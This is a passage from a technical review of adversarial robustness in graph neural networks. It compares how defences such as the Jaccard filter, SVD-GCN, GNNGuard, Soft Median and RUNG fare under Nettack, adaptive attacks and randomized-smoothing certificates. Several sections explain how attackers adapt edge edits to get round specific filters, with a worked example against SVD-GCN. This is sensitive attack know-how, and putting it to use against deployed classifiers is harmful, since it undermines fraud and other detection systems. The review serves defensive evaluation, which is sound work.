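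Retraining may explain some of the difference, because a network trained on the filtered graph can adjust its weights to the missing edges. In the 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, defences reduced Nettack's average misclassification rate from 53.6% to 23.6% in poisoning tests, but only from 49.1% to 32.2% in evasion tests. This difference between poisoning and evasion is much smaller than Jaccard-GCN's.

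The word lists could also matter, since Wu and colleagues list 1,433 distinct words for Cora-ML and Geisler and colleagues list 2,879. If papers in the second version have more words each, a fake link is more likely to join two papers that share a word by accident, and the filter won't remove it. This can't explain the result on Citeseer, where both list 3,703 words. A threshold of 0.01 deletes at least as many edges as one of zero, so the threshold isn't the cause either. Neither paper tests these explanations.

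The filter's effect on clean accuracy also differs between the two papers. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, it lowered accuracy on Cora-ML by only 0.2 points, after they excluded runs with unusually low accuracy. In the 2020 paper, the drop is nearly five points.

In Wu and colleagues' tests on Cora-ML, Nettack lowered the average margin from 0.693 to −0.839 without the defence and to 0.242 with it. They describe the remaining mistakes as few, but the defended network still misclassified 16 of the 40 targets. They also argue that the mistakes become less confident, which would help if people check uncertain predictions by hand. Their figures support this. The reported spread of 0.728 is presumably the standard deviation over the targets, in which case the defended network's wrong predictions have an average margin no lower than about −0.65, compared with −0.86 or lower without the defence.

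Wu and colleagues also ran three gradient-based attacks. Under each of them, as under Nettack, the undefended GCN classified at most 5% of the targets correctly. With the filter, it classified between 62.5% and 77.5% correctly on Cora-ML, slightly more than under Nettack. The filter therefore works against several attacks that favour the same kind of edge, at least in this setting.

### Does SVD-GCN resist other attacks?

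Geisler and colleagues say that SVD-GCN is the only defence to match theirs against Nettack, and that its designers built it specifically for that attack. Those designers, Entezari and colleagues, first studied Nettack's edits and then chose a defence that removes them.

In the same paper, SVD-GCN's large advantage under Nettack does not carry over to global attacks on a fixed network. PGD, a gradient-based attack, edited the Cora-ML graph with a budget equal to a quarter of its edges. The undefended GCN then classified 61.9% of the test papers correctly, compared with 64.1% for SVD-GCN and 71.9% for the Soft Medoid at T = 0.2. Under DICE, which picks its edits largely at random, SVD-GCN was less accurate than the undefended GCN (71.0% against 78.5%). These percentages are not comparable with failure rates.

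SVD-GCN also helps against Metattack, a global poisoning attack, with the same budget. It kept 49.6% accuracy, compared with 38.3% for the GCN and 47.4% for the Soft Medoid.

Other results from Entezari and colleagues fit their explanation of why the defence works. They tested t-PINE, a method that builds node vectors from a low-rank decomposition and has no added defence. Nettack lowered the share of targets it classified correctly only from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cora-ML and from 0.74 to 0.72 on Citeseer. On PolBlogs, where targets have far more edges and the attack budget is therefore larger, the share fell from 0.87 to 0.30. A larger star of edits has a larger singular value, so more of it remains in a low-rank version of the graph. A modified attack that deliberately aims for the large singular values reduced SVD-GCN's share on Cora-ML to 0.35.

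The ranking of the defences can reverse under a different attack. *PEANUT* (2026) presents an attack that adds new nodes to the graph, and the Jaccard filter removed many more of its fake edges than SVD did. Raising the filter's threshold to 0.05 removed still more, but also deleted more genuine edges and lowered accuracy on the clean graph.

### Newer tests and defences

The benchmark by Ngo and colleagues includes GNNGuard, which the 2020 test left out. GNNGuard was the best defence against evasion attacks with one edit, with an average misclassification rate of 5.0% over three graphs and seven attacks, including Nettack.

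Better features can make a defence of this kind stronger. *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Lei, Yi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the usual word lists with vectors from the language model RoBERTa, which represent the meaning of a text. GNNGuard then ranked near the top in evasion tests with edge edits, although earlier studies with simpler features had rated it lower. The attacks were global, with a budget of 20% of the edges, so the ranking may differ under Nettack. But GNNGuard compares nodes in the same way under either attack, and more informative vectors should make unrelated neighbours easier to identify.

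Relying on node features can make a defence more vulnerable to changes in those features. When Lei and colleagues replaced the text of 40% of the test nodes and left the edges alone, GNNGuard proved vulnerable, while an ordinary GCN held up well. Geisler and colleagues found a similar trade-off for the Soft Medoid, which became less robust to feature edits as it became more robust to edge edits.

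A recent defence tries to choose which edges to delete on firmer grounds than word similarity. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, object that existing filters don't connect their rule for deleting an edge to the errors a network will make. They start from an upper limit on the test error of a simplified GNN, which depends mainly on the quantity

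C = (2/N) · yᵀH⁻¹y

N is the number of nodes, y lists their classes as numbers, and H measures how similar each pair of nodes is after one round of averaging. C is large when nodes that are similar after averaging belong to different classes. An edge's score is how much C changes when that edge is removed, and the defence deletes the edges with the highest scores. Most classes are unknown, so the defence uses groups from a clustering algorithm instead.

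Jia and colleagues report that this defence outperforms the other robust networks they tested across several attacks. However, the score ignores the direction of the change, so an edge that greatly helps the network can score as high as one that greatly harms it. The method therefore still depends on the observation that attacks tend to add high-scoring edges.

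## Why can a high failure rate hide a weak defence?

A failed attack shows only that one set of edits didn't change the prediction; another set within the same budget might have. The failure rate under Nettack is therefore an upper bound on a network's robustness, and it can greatly overstate that robustness if the defence removes the kind of edge Nettack adds. When researchers designed attacks for particular defences, most of those defences did little or no better than an undefended GCN.

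### Why a failure rate is an upper bound

Call a target robust if no permitted set of edits makes the network misclassify it, and let R be the share of robust targets. Every attack fails on the robust targets. It may also fail on others, simply because it didn't find the edits that would have worked. For any attack, then,

R ≤ F

A second attack on the same targets can only tighten this bound. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 60 of 100 targets, and 40 of those targets are the same. Each attack alone gives a failure rate of 0.40. If a target counts as lost whenever either attack succeeds, 80 targets are lost and the rate is 0.20. The true R may be lower still. (Robustness certificates work from the other side and give a lower bound.)

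A network's failure rate is an upper bound on R, and the bound may be tighter for one network than for another. If R is 0.05 for two networks, but the attack finds nearly every weakness of the first and few of the second, their failure rates might be 0.06 and 0.60. Nettack is prone to this problem because it ranks edges by their effect on an undefended linear GCN, which works well for attacking an ordinary GCN but may work badly against a defended network.

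The Jaccard filter, for instance, deletes links between papers with no words in common. Nettack doesn't account for the filter, so it may use its whole budget on such links and fail on every target. A slightly lower-ranked link, to a paper that shares one word with the target, might have made the network misclassify it. In this case the failure rate mostly measures the overlap between the links Nettack ranks highest and those the filter deletes.

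*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) argues that many defences have this weakness because of how they are designed. Their designers look for a property that separates fake edges from genuine ones, often by studying a single attack such as Nettack, and then build a filter on that property. An attacker who knows about the filter can restrict the search to edges that pass it.

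### Seven defences under attacks designed for them

Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 published defences and found that almost none of their designers had used adaptive attacks. Before running any experiments, they sorted the defences into categories and chose seven to test, usually the most cited in each category. They chose the Jaccard filter, SVD-GCN, RGCN, GNNGuard and Soft Median, which is closely related to the Soft Medoid and weights inputs by their distance from the median. They also chose ProGNN, which learns a cleaned-up graph while it trains, and GRAND, which trains on many randomly altered copies of the features and rewards consistent predictions.

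They tested each defence on Cora-ML and Citeseer against global and local (targeted) attacks, each as evasion and as poisoning. In the local setting they attacked 120 target nodes per data split, grouped by degree, with budgets of up to 200% of the target's degree. A paper with three citations could therefore face up to six edits, one more than Nettack's usual budget allows. They limited only the number of edits, leaving out Nettack's test of the degree distribution because earlier work had found that it barely hinders an attack.

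Nettack was the non-adaptive attack in this setting. It chose its edits using a linear GCN, and the experimenters applied them unchanged to each defended network. The adaptive attacks used full knowledge of the data, the weights and the defence, and searched for edits in several ways. One of them, greedy brute force, tests each possible one-edge change near the target on the defended network itself and keeps the most harmful one. This method adapts to any defence automatically, and it was often the strongest local attack.

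To summarise a whole range of budgets in one number, they used the area under a curve. Let c(b) be the share of targets still classified correctly at budget b, where b is a multiple of the target's degree and the attacker uses the strongest attack found for that budget. The score is

AUC = ∫ c(b) db, for b from 0 to 2

Dividing the area by 2 gives the average share of correct targets over all budgets. A network scores well if it starts out accurate and its accuracy on the targets falls slowly as the budget grows. For global attacks, they counted only the area above the accuracy of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network that uses the papers' words and ignores the citations. Once a GNN is less accurate than the MLP, its operator would do better to discard the graph.

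These robustness scores were 40% lower on average under adaptive attacks than under non-adaptive ones. Most defences did little or no better than an undefended GCN, and some did worse. The non-adaptive attacks in this comparison were stronger than the ones defence designers typically use, so the drop from the originally published results may be even larger.

The attacker needs to know the defence mechanism more than the trained weights. Replacing the surrogate's weights with those of the defended network rarely made Nettack stronger, but adapting its edge scores to the filter made the attack much stronger for the defences where the experimenters did so. They had a first working attack on the Jaccard filter after about half an hour, and one on SVD-GCN after three days.

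The comparison with the GCN may even make the defences look stronger than they are. Researchers have spent years developing attacks for the GCN, so its bound is probably tighter than those of the seven defences. The results for Soft Median need particular care because they rest on fewer attacks, as greedy brute force was too slow to run against it.

### How SVD-GCN loses its protection

SVD-GCN did as well as any defence against Nettack in the 2020 test because it keeps only the strongest patterns in the adjacency matrix, and most of Nettack's edits aren't part of those patterns.

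A small invented graph shows why this protection depends on the attacker not knowing about it. The target paper has no citations yet, and the other 12 papers are all on another topic. Ten of those 12 are all linked to one another, and the remaining two are linked only to each other. The score for the target's true topic is 1 higher than the score for the wrong topic at the target, and 1 lower at every other paper. The filter keeps only the strongest pattern, the group of ten. The attacker may add one link. The table gives the target's margin in a linear GCN like Nettack's surrogate, with and without the filter.

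| New link | Margin without filter | Margin with filter |
|---|---|---|
| To one of the pair | −0.09 | 1.00 |
| To one of the group of ten | −0.01 | −0.08 |

Nettack computes its scores without the filter, so it links the target to one of the pair, whose low degree gives the link more weight. The filter then deletes this link along with the rest of the pair's structure. The target's classification again depends on its own words, so the attack counts as a failure. An attacker who takes the filter into account chooses the group of ten instead and succeeds with the same budget. The failure rate for this target therefore drops from 1 to 0, although the network is the same in both attacks.

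The filter even makes the second link more harmful, lowering the margin from −0.01 to −0.08. It replaces the target's single link of weight 1 to one member of the group with ten links of weight about 0.1, one to each member. Together, these shift the target's prediction more than the original link did.

In real citation graphs, the strongest patterns also concentrate on relatively few nodes. Mujkanovic and colleagues estimated how much of each possible edge would survive the filter and used this to discount the edge's effect. They kept 50 patterns for a version of Cora-ML with 2,485 papers, so the estimate averages only about 2% over all possible edges. The filter therefore removes most of the effect of an attack that ignores it. Edges involving the few dominant nodes survive much better, so an attack that concentrates on them loses little of its effect.

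The only exact figures they give for SVD-GCN are for global attacks. On Cora-ML, an adaptive evasion attack that changed 5% of the edges lowered its accuracy to 9%, which is worse than guessing among seven topics. Poisoning with a 2.5% budget lowered it to 24%. In the 2020 test, transferred PGD edits changed a quarter of the edges but left accuracy at 64.1%. The settings also differ in other ways, possibly including the number of patterns kept, but those differences are unlikely to explain why the adaptive evasion attack lowered accuracy so much further with a fifth of the budget.

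SVD-GCN's designers had seen part of this problem, but under their own modified attack the defence looked weaker but still useful. Under the later attacks, it was much worse than no defence. One possible reason, suggested by the invented graph, is that low-rank filtering can amplify the fake edges that survive it. The filter also weakens many genuine edges, so the fake ones have more relative influence.

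### How many targets survive an adaptive attack?

The figures for targeted evasion come from *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2023). They ran PGD directly on each defended network, again adapting the attack to the defence, and reported the percentage of Cora-ML targets still classified correctly. Budgets are percentages of the target's degree. The last column averages the results over all budgets from 0 to 200%, calculated from the other columns in the same way as the AUC.

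| Network | 0% | 20% | 50% | 100% | 150% | 200% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.7 | 40.7 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 81.3 | 46.0 | 17.3 | 4.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 15 |
| RGCN | 84.6 | 46.0 | 18.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15 |
| ProGNN | 84.7 | 47.3 | 21.3 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15 |
| GRAND | 84.0 | 47.3 | 18.7 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 16 |
| GNNGuard | 82.7 | 44.0 | 30.7 | 14.0 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 21 |
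| Soft Median | 80.0 | 72.7 | 62.7 | 46.7 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 40 |
| RUNG | 84.0 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 70.7 | 69.3 | 69.3 | 72 |
| MLP (no graph) | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 73 |

Jaccard-GCN, RGCN, ProGNN and GRAND are at most about nine points better than the undefended GCN at any budget. The results varied by roughly five to ten points between the five data splits, so much of this advantage could be noise. GNNGuard does somewhat better at medium budgets, but when the attack makes as many edits as the target has edges, it misclassifies six of every seven targets. Soft Median is clearly more robust up to that budget, but its robustness then collapses too.

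Under transferred Nettack edits in 2020, Jaccard-GCN still classified 26% of its Cora-ML targets correctly, and RGCN 35%. The budget was the target's degree plus two, which is 167% of the degree for a paper with three citations. In the new table, at a budget of 150%, both classify less than 1% correctly. Part of this fall is not specific to the defences, because an attack that uses a network's own weights is stronger against any network. The undefended GCN also drops, from 18% to zero. The change in RGCN's lead over the GCN, from 17 points to less than one, is better evidence about the defence.

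#### A filter that holds up better

RUNG, Hou and colleagues' defence, also ignores links between very different nodes, yet it still classifies 69% of its targets correctly at the largest budget. To explain this, they start with Soft Median and two similar defences, which limit how hard each unusual neighbour can pull on a node but never reduce the pull to zero. In the simplest case, a neighbour at distance y gets a weight of 1/y, so its pull is y · 1/y = 1 at any distance. Ten fake neighbours then pull ten times as hard as one, so the error grows with the budget.

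RUNG uses the weight

max( 0, 1/y − 1/γ )

where y is the distance between the vectors of the two linked nodes, after an adjustment for their degrees, and γ is a cut-off. With γ = 3, a neighbour at distance 0.5 gets a weight of 1.67, one at distance 2 gets 0.17, and one at distance 3 or more gets nothing. When Hou and colleagues examined the edges that the adaptive attack had added, they found that RUNG had pushed the attacker towards neighbours quite similar to the target. Such neighbours can't move the prediction very far.

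A filter can still work when the attacker knows about it. The Jaccard filter fails because a paper on the wrong topic can pass it by sharing one word with the target, and still do a lot of damage. RUNG instead measures the differences between vectors that the network has computed, and links that pass this filter seem to do much less harm.

At budgets of 50% and above, RUNG is no better, within the margin of error, than an MLP, which ignores the citations. Its main achievement against strong attacks is therefore to do little worse than the MLP. Its score is also an upper bound, because a stronger attack could lower it, and the attack used was a gradient-based one by RUNG's own designers. Such an attack can miss an edge that would help the attacker if a cut-off has set the edge's weight to zero. For this reason, Mujkanovic and colleagues advise switching off these cut-offs during the search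 and restoring them for the final evaluation. A search that doesn't use gradients would be a valuable second test.

### Better searches keep lowering the scores

An attacker with full knowledge of a network may still miss the most harmful edits. *EvA* uses a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of candidate sets of edits, combines the best ones, changes some edges at random and repeats. It needs only the network's output, so it can be run against any defence without being adapted to it.

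In targeted evasion attacks on Cora-ML with up to ten edits, PR-BCD, the gradient attack for large graphs, failed on 16 nodes and EvA on only two. PR-BCD was better with a single edit, but EvA was better with two or more, probably because gradients estimate the effect of each edge separately. The combined effect of two edges can differ from the sum of their separate effects or even have the opposite sign. Testing with PR-BCD alone would have counted 14 vulnerable nodes as robust.

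In global attacks, EvA lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points more, on average, than the best earlier attack. For many networks, including some defended ones, changing about 5% of the edges lowered accuracy below that of an MLP. Against Soft Median, the attack had to change at least 20%. Soft Median was also among the better defences in the tests by Hou and colleagues, and the agreement between two very different searches is better evidence that it is robust than either result alone.

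Some networks resist standard attacks only because those attacks can't compute useful gradients. One example is graph transformers, a newer type of GNN in which every node can use information from every other node. They rely on quantities such as the length of the shortest path between two nodes, which changes in whole steps and so provides no useful gradient. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) replaced these parts with smooth approximations during the attack, then tested the resulting edits on the original, unmodified networks. Five popular designs were fragile in many cases, sometimes more so than older GNNs. On two graph datasets of news articles, where the task was to classify whole graphs, adding nodes through changes to 2% of the edges could halve accuracy. Training the transformers on the edited graphs made them much more robust.

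### What if the attacker doesn't know the defence?

A defender can reply that these tests assume an unrealistically well-informed attacker. Mujkanovic and colleagues accept part of this, noting that transfer attacks also matter for security because a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model and the data. Ngo and colleagues assume such limited knowledge in their benchmark. Neither attacker nor defender knows the other's model or strategy, and the attacker uses the same surrogate whichever defence is in place.

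Real attackers may also be unable to make the edits these experiments allow. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, points out that many attacks assume the attacker can rewrite any edge, and that robustness therefore matters more in practice in some settings than in others. A fraudster can open accounts and send payments, but usually can't delete a transaction between two strangers.

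Nettack's failure rate is the relevant number for an attacker who computes edits on a plain GCN and can't check whether they work. It estimates how well that strategy performs, and a defender can legitimately quote it as long as the threat model is clear. But if the attacker changes in small ways, the number no longer applies.

One such change is to use a different surrogate. An attacker who doesn't know which defence is in use can still choose edits that work on several defended networks. In the tests of the seven defences, edits designed to attack one often damaged others too. For poisoning, a combination of edits found on RGCN and ProGNN came close to the strongest transfer attack on every network.

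An attacker may also have access to the network's predictions. Greedy brute force and EvA need no knowledge of the defence, but they have to query it many times. For a paper with three citations and a budget of three edits, greedy brute force needs on the order of 20,000 evaluations on Cora-ML. An operator might notice or block so many queries, and the *EvA* paper concedes that the number of evaluations its attack needs can be unrealistic. But an attacker who can obtain a copy of the model can query it without being noticed or blocked. Defences are also hard to keep secret when their designers publish the code, and half an hour was enough for a first attack on the Jaccard filter.

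In the 2026 benchmark, Ngo and colleagues ran PR-BCD both with a fixed surrogate and directly against the defended networks, and found only marginal differences. This seems to support the defenders, and it agrees with the earlier finding that knowing the weights rarely helps Nettack. It doesn't contradict the collapse of SVD-GCN, because Ngo and colleagues deliberately left out attacks designed to get around a defence's core mechanism. Running a standard gradient attack directly on a defended network isn't enough to test the defence if it blocks the gradients. In GNNGuard's published code, for example, the step that removes dissimilar neighbours also suppresses the gradient for those edges, and an attacker has to rearrange the calculation to recover it.

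### Do designers now test their own defences this way?

Some designers test their own defences with adaptive attacks, and a few did so early. In their 2021 paper, Geisler and colleagues attacked their own Soft Median this way and remarked that most GNN defences hadn't been studied under adaptive attack. Designers are well placed to run these tests because they know the mechanism best, though they have little incentive to break their own work. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a defence must make a reasonable effort to attack it adaptively.

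They also published the edited graphs from their experiments as a "unit test", a first check that needs little computation. The collection contains about 2,700 graphs based on Cora-ML and Citeseer, with budgets of up to 15% of the edges. *GPromptShield* (2026), which presents a defence for GNNs adapted to new tasks through learned prompts, uses this collection. A network that fails on these graphs isn't robust, but one that passes has only resisted edits designed for seven older defences. For a new defence, the unit test is therefore still a transfer attack. Hou and colleagues found that every transfer attack on RUNG was weaker than the adaptive one. Even edits computed on another copy of RUNG, with the same design but different trained weights, did slightly less damage.

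Other recent papers test the two kinds of attack separately. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) first compares its defence with others under three non-adaptive attacks, then tests whether it stays robust under an adaptive one. This at least avoids using a good score against transferred attacks as a substitute for the harder, adaptive test.

*RGDM* (2026) describes a defence that adds synthetic structure to the graph before training an existing robust network, SG-GSR. In the standard poisoning test, the attacker edits the graph before this step. In the adaptive version, the attacker knows about the step and edits the finished graph instead, using Metattack with a budget of 25%. The defence still improved on SG-GSR alone, with a statistically significant gain on every dataset. However, Metattack in its usual form computes its edits on an ordinary GCN, so even the adaptive attack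 may not exploit the weaknesses of SG-GSR itself. *RGDM* says the result supports robustness to the tested attacks at this budget, "not certification against arbitrary white box attacks".

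## Do robustness certificates agree with the failure rate?

Certificates and failure rates agree about the Soft Medoid but not about SVD-GCN. In Geisler and colleagues' 2020 tests on Cora-ML, SVD-GCN had the highest failure rate under Nettack and the lowest certified score. The undefended GCN had a better certified score than SVD-GCN, Jaccard-GCN and RGCN, although all three had higher failure rates.

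### What a certificate proves

A robustness certificate is a proof that no edit within a stated size changes a prediction. It covers every attack within that size, including attacks that nobody has invented yet and attacks by someone who knows the defence.

Let C be the share of targets that have both a correct prediction and a certificate. R is again the share that are truly robust, and F is the failure rate under some attack. For the same network, targets and budget,

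C ≤ R ≤ F

A target without a certificate can still be robust, because the method of proof may be too weak to show it. Suppose a certificate covers 30 of 100 targets and an attack fails on 62, including those 30. Then 30 targets are robust, 38 are vulnerable, and the other 32 could be either.

The first certificates for GNNs worked only for a small class of networks. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) introduced one that works for any GNN because it needs only the network's outputs. Geisler and colleagues used this method.

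### Voting over noisy copies of the graph

The method is a form of randomized smoothing. It builds a new classifier, the smoothed model, around an existing network, the base model:

1. Make a noisy copy of the graph by deleting each existing edge with probability p₋ and adding each missing edge with probability p₊.
2. Use the base model to classify the target in this copy.
3. Repeat this many times and predict the class with the most votes.

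Geisler and colleagues set p₋ to 0.4 and p₊ to 0.001, and used 10,000 copies. p₊, the probability of adding an edge, has to be much smaller because a graph has far more missing edges than existing ones. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that with p₊ = 0.01, each paper in Cora-ML would gain about 28 random links, compared with an average of about six real ones. Even with p₊ = 0.001, each paper gains about 2.8 random links and keeps about 3.4 real ones, so nearly half the edges in each copy are random.

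Suppose an attacker adds one edge, e. The table shows how often e occurs in noisy copies of the clean graph and of the edited graph.

| | Copies of the clean graph | Copies of the edited graph |
|---|---|---|
| Without e | 0.999 | 0.4 |
| With e | 0.001 | 0.6 |

The noise treats every other edge the same way in both graphs. Among copies without e, the base model is therefore correct equally often whichever graph they came from, and the same is true among copies with e. Call these two shares a (without e) and b (with e). The share of correct votes is

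clean graph: p = 0.999a + 0.001b  
edited graph: p′ = 0.4a + 0.6b

The defender can estimate p by counting votes on the clean graph, but b depends on which of Cora-ML's roughly 3.9 million missing edges the attacker adds. The certificate therefore assumes the worst case consistent with p, in which every wrong vote comes from a copy that contains e. Then a = 1 and b = (p − 0.999)/0.001. The true class keeps its majority on the edited graph if p′ is above 0.5, which requires b > 1/6 and therefore p > 0.99917.

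Deletions are much easier to certify. An existing edge is missing from 40% of the copies of the clean graph, so the votes already include many predictions made without it. By the same calculation, certifying a deletion requires only p > 0.80.

For a attack with several edits, let r_a be the number of added edges and r_d the number of deleted ones. The calculation sorts the copies by q, the number of these r_a + r_d edges that the noise has flipped relative to the clean graph. Each copy in group q is

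η_q = [p₊/(1 − p₋)]^(q − r_d) · [p₋/(1 − p₊)]^(q − r_a)

times as likely to arise from the clean graph as from the edited one. In the worst case, the correct votes fill the groups with the highest ratios first, since those groups are rarest among copies of the edited graph. There are only r_a + r_d + 1 groups, however large the graph is, so this step is fast.

With the settings above, the true class needs at least these shares of the votes on the clean graph:

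| Number of edges | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | 99.917% | 99.942% | 99.9998% |
| Deleted | 80.0% | 92.0% | 96.8% |

The defender also has to allow for sampling error. If all 10,000 votes agree, the defender can be 95% confident only that p is above 99.97%. That is enough to certify a prediction against two added edges or about eight deleted ones. Certifying it against three added edges would take about 1.5 million unanimous votes.

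### The certified scores

The largest number of added edges that a certificate covers is the prediction's addition radius, and the deletion radius is the equivalent for deleted edges. Let C(r_a, r_d) be the share of test papers with a correct prediction and a certificate against r_a additions and r_d deletions together. Geisler and colleagues combine these shares into one score, the accumulated certifications:

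AC = Σ C(r_a, r_d) − C(0, 0)

The sum runs over all pairs of radii except (0, 0), where C(0, 0) is the smoothed model's accuracy without an attack. If 40% of the papers have a certificate against one deletion, 20% against two deletions and 10% against one addition, and there are no other certificates, AC is 0.7.

The table ranks five of the networks on Cora-ML by failure rate and by AC. The last column gives the average addition radius of the correctly classified papers.

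| Network | Failure rate under Nettack | Rank | AC | Rank | Average addition radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-GCN | 0.64 | 1 | 0.84 | 5 | 0.11 |
| Soft Medoid with diffusion, T = 0.2 | 0.62 | 2 | 5.60 | 1 | 0.89 |
| RGCN | 0.35 | 3 | 1.46 | 3 | 0.15 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 0.26 | 4 | 0.86 | 4 | 0.02 |
| GCN | 0.18 | 5 | 1.84 | 2 | 0.25 |

The differences in failure rate between SVD-GCN and the Soft Medoid, and in AC between SVD-GCN and Jaccard-GCN, are within the error. The Soft Medoid's lead in AC is much larger than the error.

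The pattern is similar on Citeseer. The Soft Medoid has an AC of 4.69, compared with 1.24 for the GCN and 0.52 for SVD-GCN. SVD-GCN did well under Nettack there too, but its score for additions alone is 0.00, so it had practically no certificates against even one added edge. Jaccard-GCN scores slightly higher than the GCN (1.42), but not for additions alone.

SVD-GCN probably does badly because the noise affects the whole graph. The noise removes 40% of all edges and adds thousands of random ones, so it can change the patterns that the filter keeps, whereas Nettack makes only a few edits around one target. The smoothed SVD-GCN still classifies 77% of the papers correctly, so the true class usually wins the vote, but the votes seem too divided for large radii. SVD-GCN is also the weakest of the five against deletions alone, scoring 2.39 compared with 4.42 for the GCN.

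Jaccard-GCN's filter can't remove all the random links either. A Cora-ML paper has about 51 distinct words in its feature list, so two unrelated papers would share 0.9 words on average even if all words were equally common. Some words are much more common than others, which makes a chance match more likely. These chance matches don't explain why the filter scores lower than no filter.

The results of later adaptive attacks match the ranking by certificate better than the ranking by failure rate. Under those attacks, SVD-GCN, Jaccard-GCN and RGCN kept little or no advantage over the GCN, whereas Soft Median was more robust.

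A network can get a good certified score without being a defence. APPNP, an ordinary GNN that spreads its predictions through the graph by random walks, has an AC of 3.37 on Cora-ML, compared with 1.84 for the GCN. Diffusion alone raises the GCN's score only to 1.98, and it also adds little under Nettack.

### What the scores leave open

The certificates apply to the smoothed model, whereas Nettack's failure rates are for the base model. The two have almost the same accuracy on the clean graph (81.6% and 82.3% for the GCN), but they can respond differently to an attack. A fake edge is always present when the base model classifies the edited graph, but it appears in only 60% of the copies used in the smoothed model's vote. Geisler and colleagues cite an argument that a smoothed model can be robust only if its base model withstands the noise. A high AC is therefore indirect evidence that the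 base model is robust. An operator who wants the guarantee has to use the smoothed model and run the network thousands of times.

The guarantee is also probabilistic, since at a 95% confidence level the estimate behind a certificate can be too high up to 5% of the time. Bojchevski and colleagues used a million copies and a 99% confidence level, and still certified all the test papers in Cora-ML against feature edits in less than 25 minutes.

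A low score doesn't prove that a network is weak, because the calculation uses only the vote share. It assumes that the attacker's edge could account for all the wrong votes, even if no edge could do so. Edge edits can't affect a network that ignores the graph, but with 10,000 copies and these settings, this method could certify such a network against at most two added edges.

The certified radii are also smaller than Nettack's usual budget, which is the target's degree plus two. Even a paper with a single citation has a budget of three, and Nettack can use all of it to add edges. No certificate from this experiment covers three added edges, so C is zero for every network at Nettack's budget. If the smoothed and base models are equally robust, the inequality then gives only 0 ≤ R ≤ 0.62 for the Soft Medoid.

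Deletion radii are larger, and they can help against added edges if the operator certifies the graph after a possible attack. If an attacker has added five edges, deleting them restores the original graph, so a certificate against five deletions would prove that the fake edges hadn't changed the prediction. Bojchevski and colleagues recommend this approach when attackers are more likely to add edges than remove them. But the true class would need about 99.5% of the votes with the fake edges in the graph, which is unlikely for a target that Nettack has attacked successfully.

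### How far do newer certificates reach?

Covering more added edges requires a higher p₊, which soon ruins the graph. In *AuditVotes*, Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) try to repair each noisy copy before the base model classifies it, by removing and adding edges according to how similar the papers' features are. They then leave out the base model's low-confidence votes. They prove that the guarantee still holds with both steps.

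On Citeseer, this raised certified accuracy against up to 20 added edges from 14.7% to 72.6%. Ordinary smoothing at this noise level also had a clean accuracy of 14.7%, about what guessing among Citeseer's six topics would achieve, so its predictions were very stable but useless. Lai and colleagues also tested their defence with Nettack and another attack, and report an accuracy of 83.3% on Cora-ML with five edited edges per node. The certificate and the attack tests therefore both give good results. The repair step resembles the Jaccard filter, but an attacker who knows about it still can't get around the certificate without making more edits than it covers.

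Other certificates use voting without random noise. *AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) uses a fixed rule to divide the edges into many groups, and the network votes once on each group. Adding or deleting an edge affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote. The prediction therefore cannot change if the number of edits is less than half the winning class's lead. If 460 of 500 groups vote for one class and 40 for another, the lead is 420, and up to 209 edits are certain not to change the prediction. *AGNNCert* reports about 70% certified accuracy against 200 edited edges.

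Such a large radius can be less impressive than it looks, because an MLP ignores the edges and so keeps its full accuracy under any number of edge edits. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls a certificate trivial if its certified accuracy is below an MLP's. It found that the edge certificates in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025), which also rely on voting over groups, are trivial by this definition.

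The same comparison matters for *AGNNCert*. Certifying 200 edits requires at least 400 groups, and dividing Cora-ML's 7,981 edges among 400 groups would leave about 20 edges in each for 2,810 papers. Most votes would then depend on a paper's words alone. The Soft Medoid's certificates from 2020 also look weak. Its score for additions alone is 0.66, and its certificates cover at most two additions, so no more than 33% of the papers can have a certificate against two. By comparison, an MLP classified 72.6% of the Cora-ML targets correctly in tests by Hou and colleagues, who chose their nodes differently.

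Gosch and colleagues address the shortage of edges by adding synthetic ones to each group, between papers that a first network confidently assigns to the same class. This raised certified accuracy above the MLP's accuracy on Cora-ML and PubMed, a larger citation graph, even with 800 groups. The method covers poisoning but not evasion, and it relies on homophily.

Exact verification could close the gap between C and F, because it decides whether a harmful edit exists for the network itself, without a smoothed model. The number of possible edits makes this difficult, so earlier exact tools for structural edits typically handled only deletions. The verifier in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) also handles additions, with limits on the number of edits per node and in the whole graph. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural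 Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) verifies networks against changes to features but leaves structural changes for future work.

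## How much do the targets, the budget and the tuning change the score?

With five edge edits per target, Nettack made a retrained GCN misclassify 96% of the Cora targets in the *DefenseVGAE* test but only 63% in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues. The two tests differ in details such as the choice of target nodes and the network's configuration, and such details can change a score by as much as a defence does.

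### One protocol for seven attacks

Ngo and colleagues ran seven attacks against four undefended and nine defended networks under the same rules. They used six graphs: three homophilous citation graphs (Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed), two heterophilous graphs of Wikipedia pages (Chameleon and Squirrel), and OGB-ArXiv, a citation graph of 169,343 papers. The benchmark took 453,461 training runs, more than three quarters of which were only for finding good settings for the networks.

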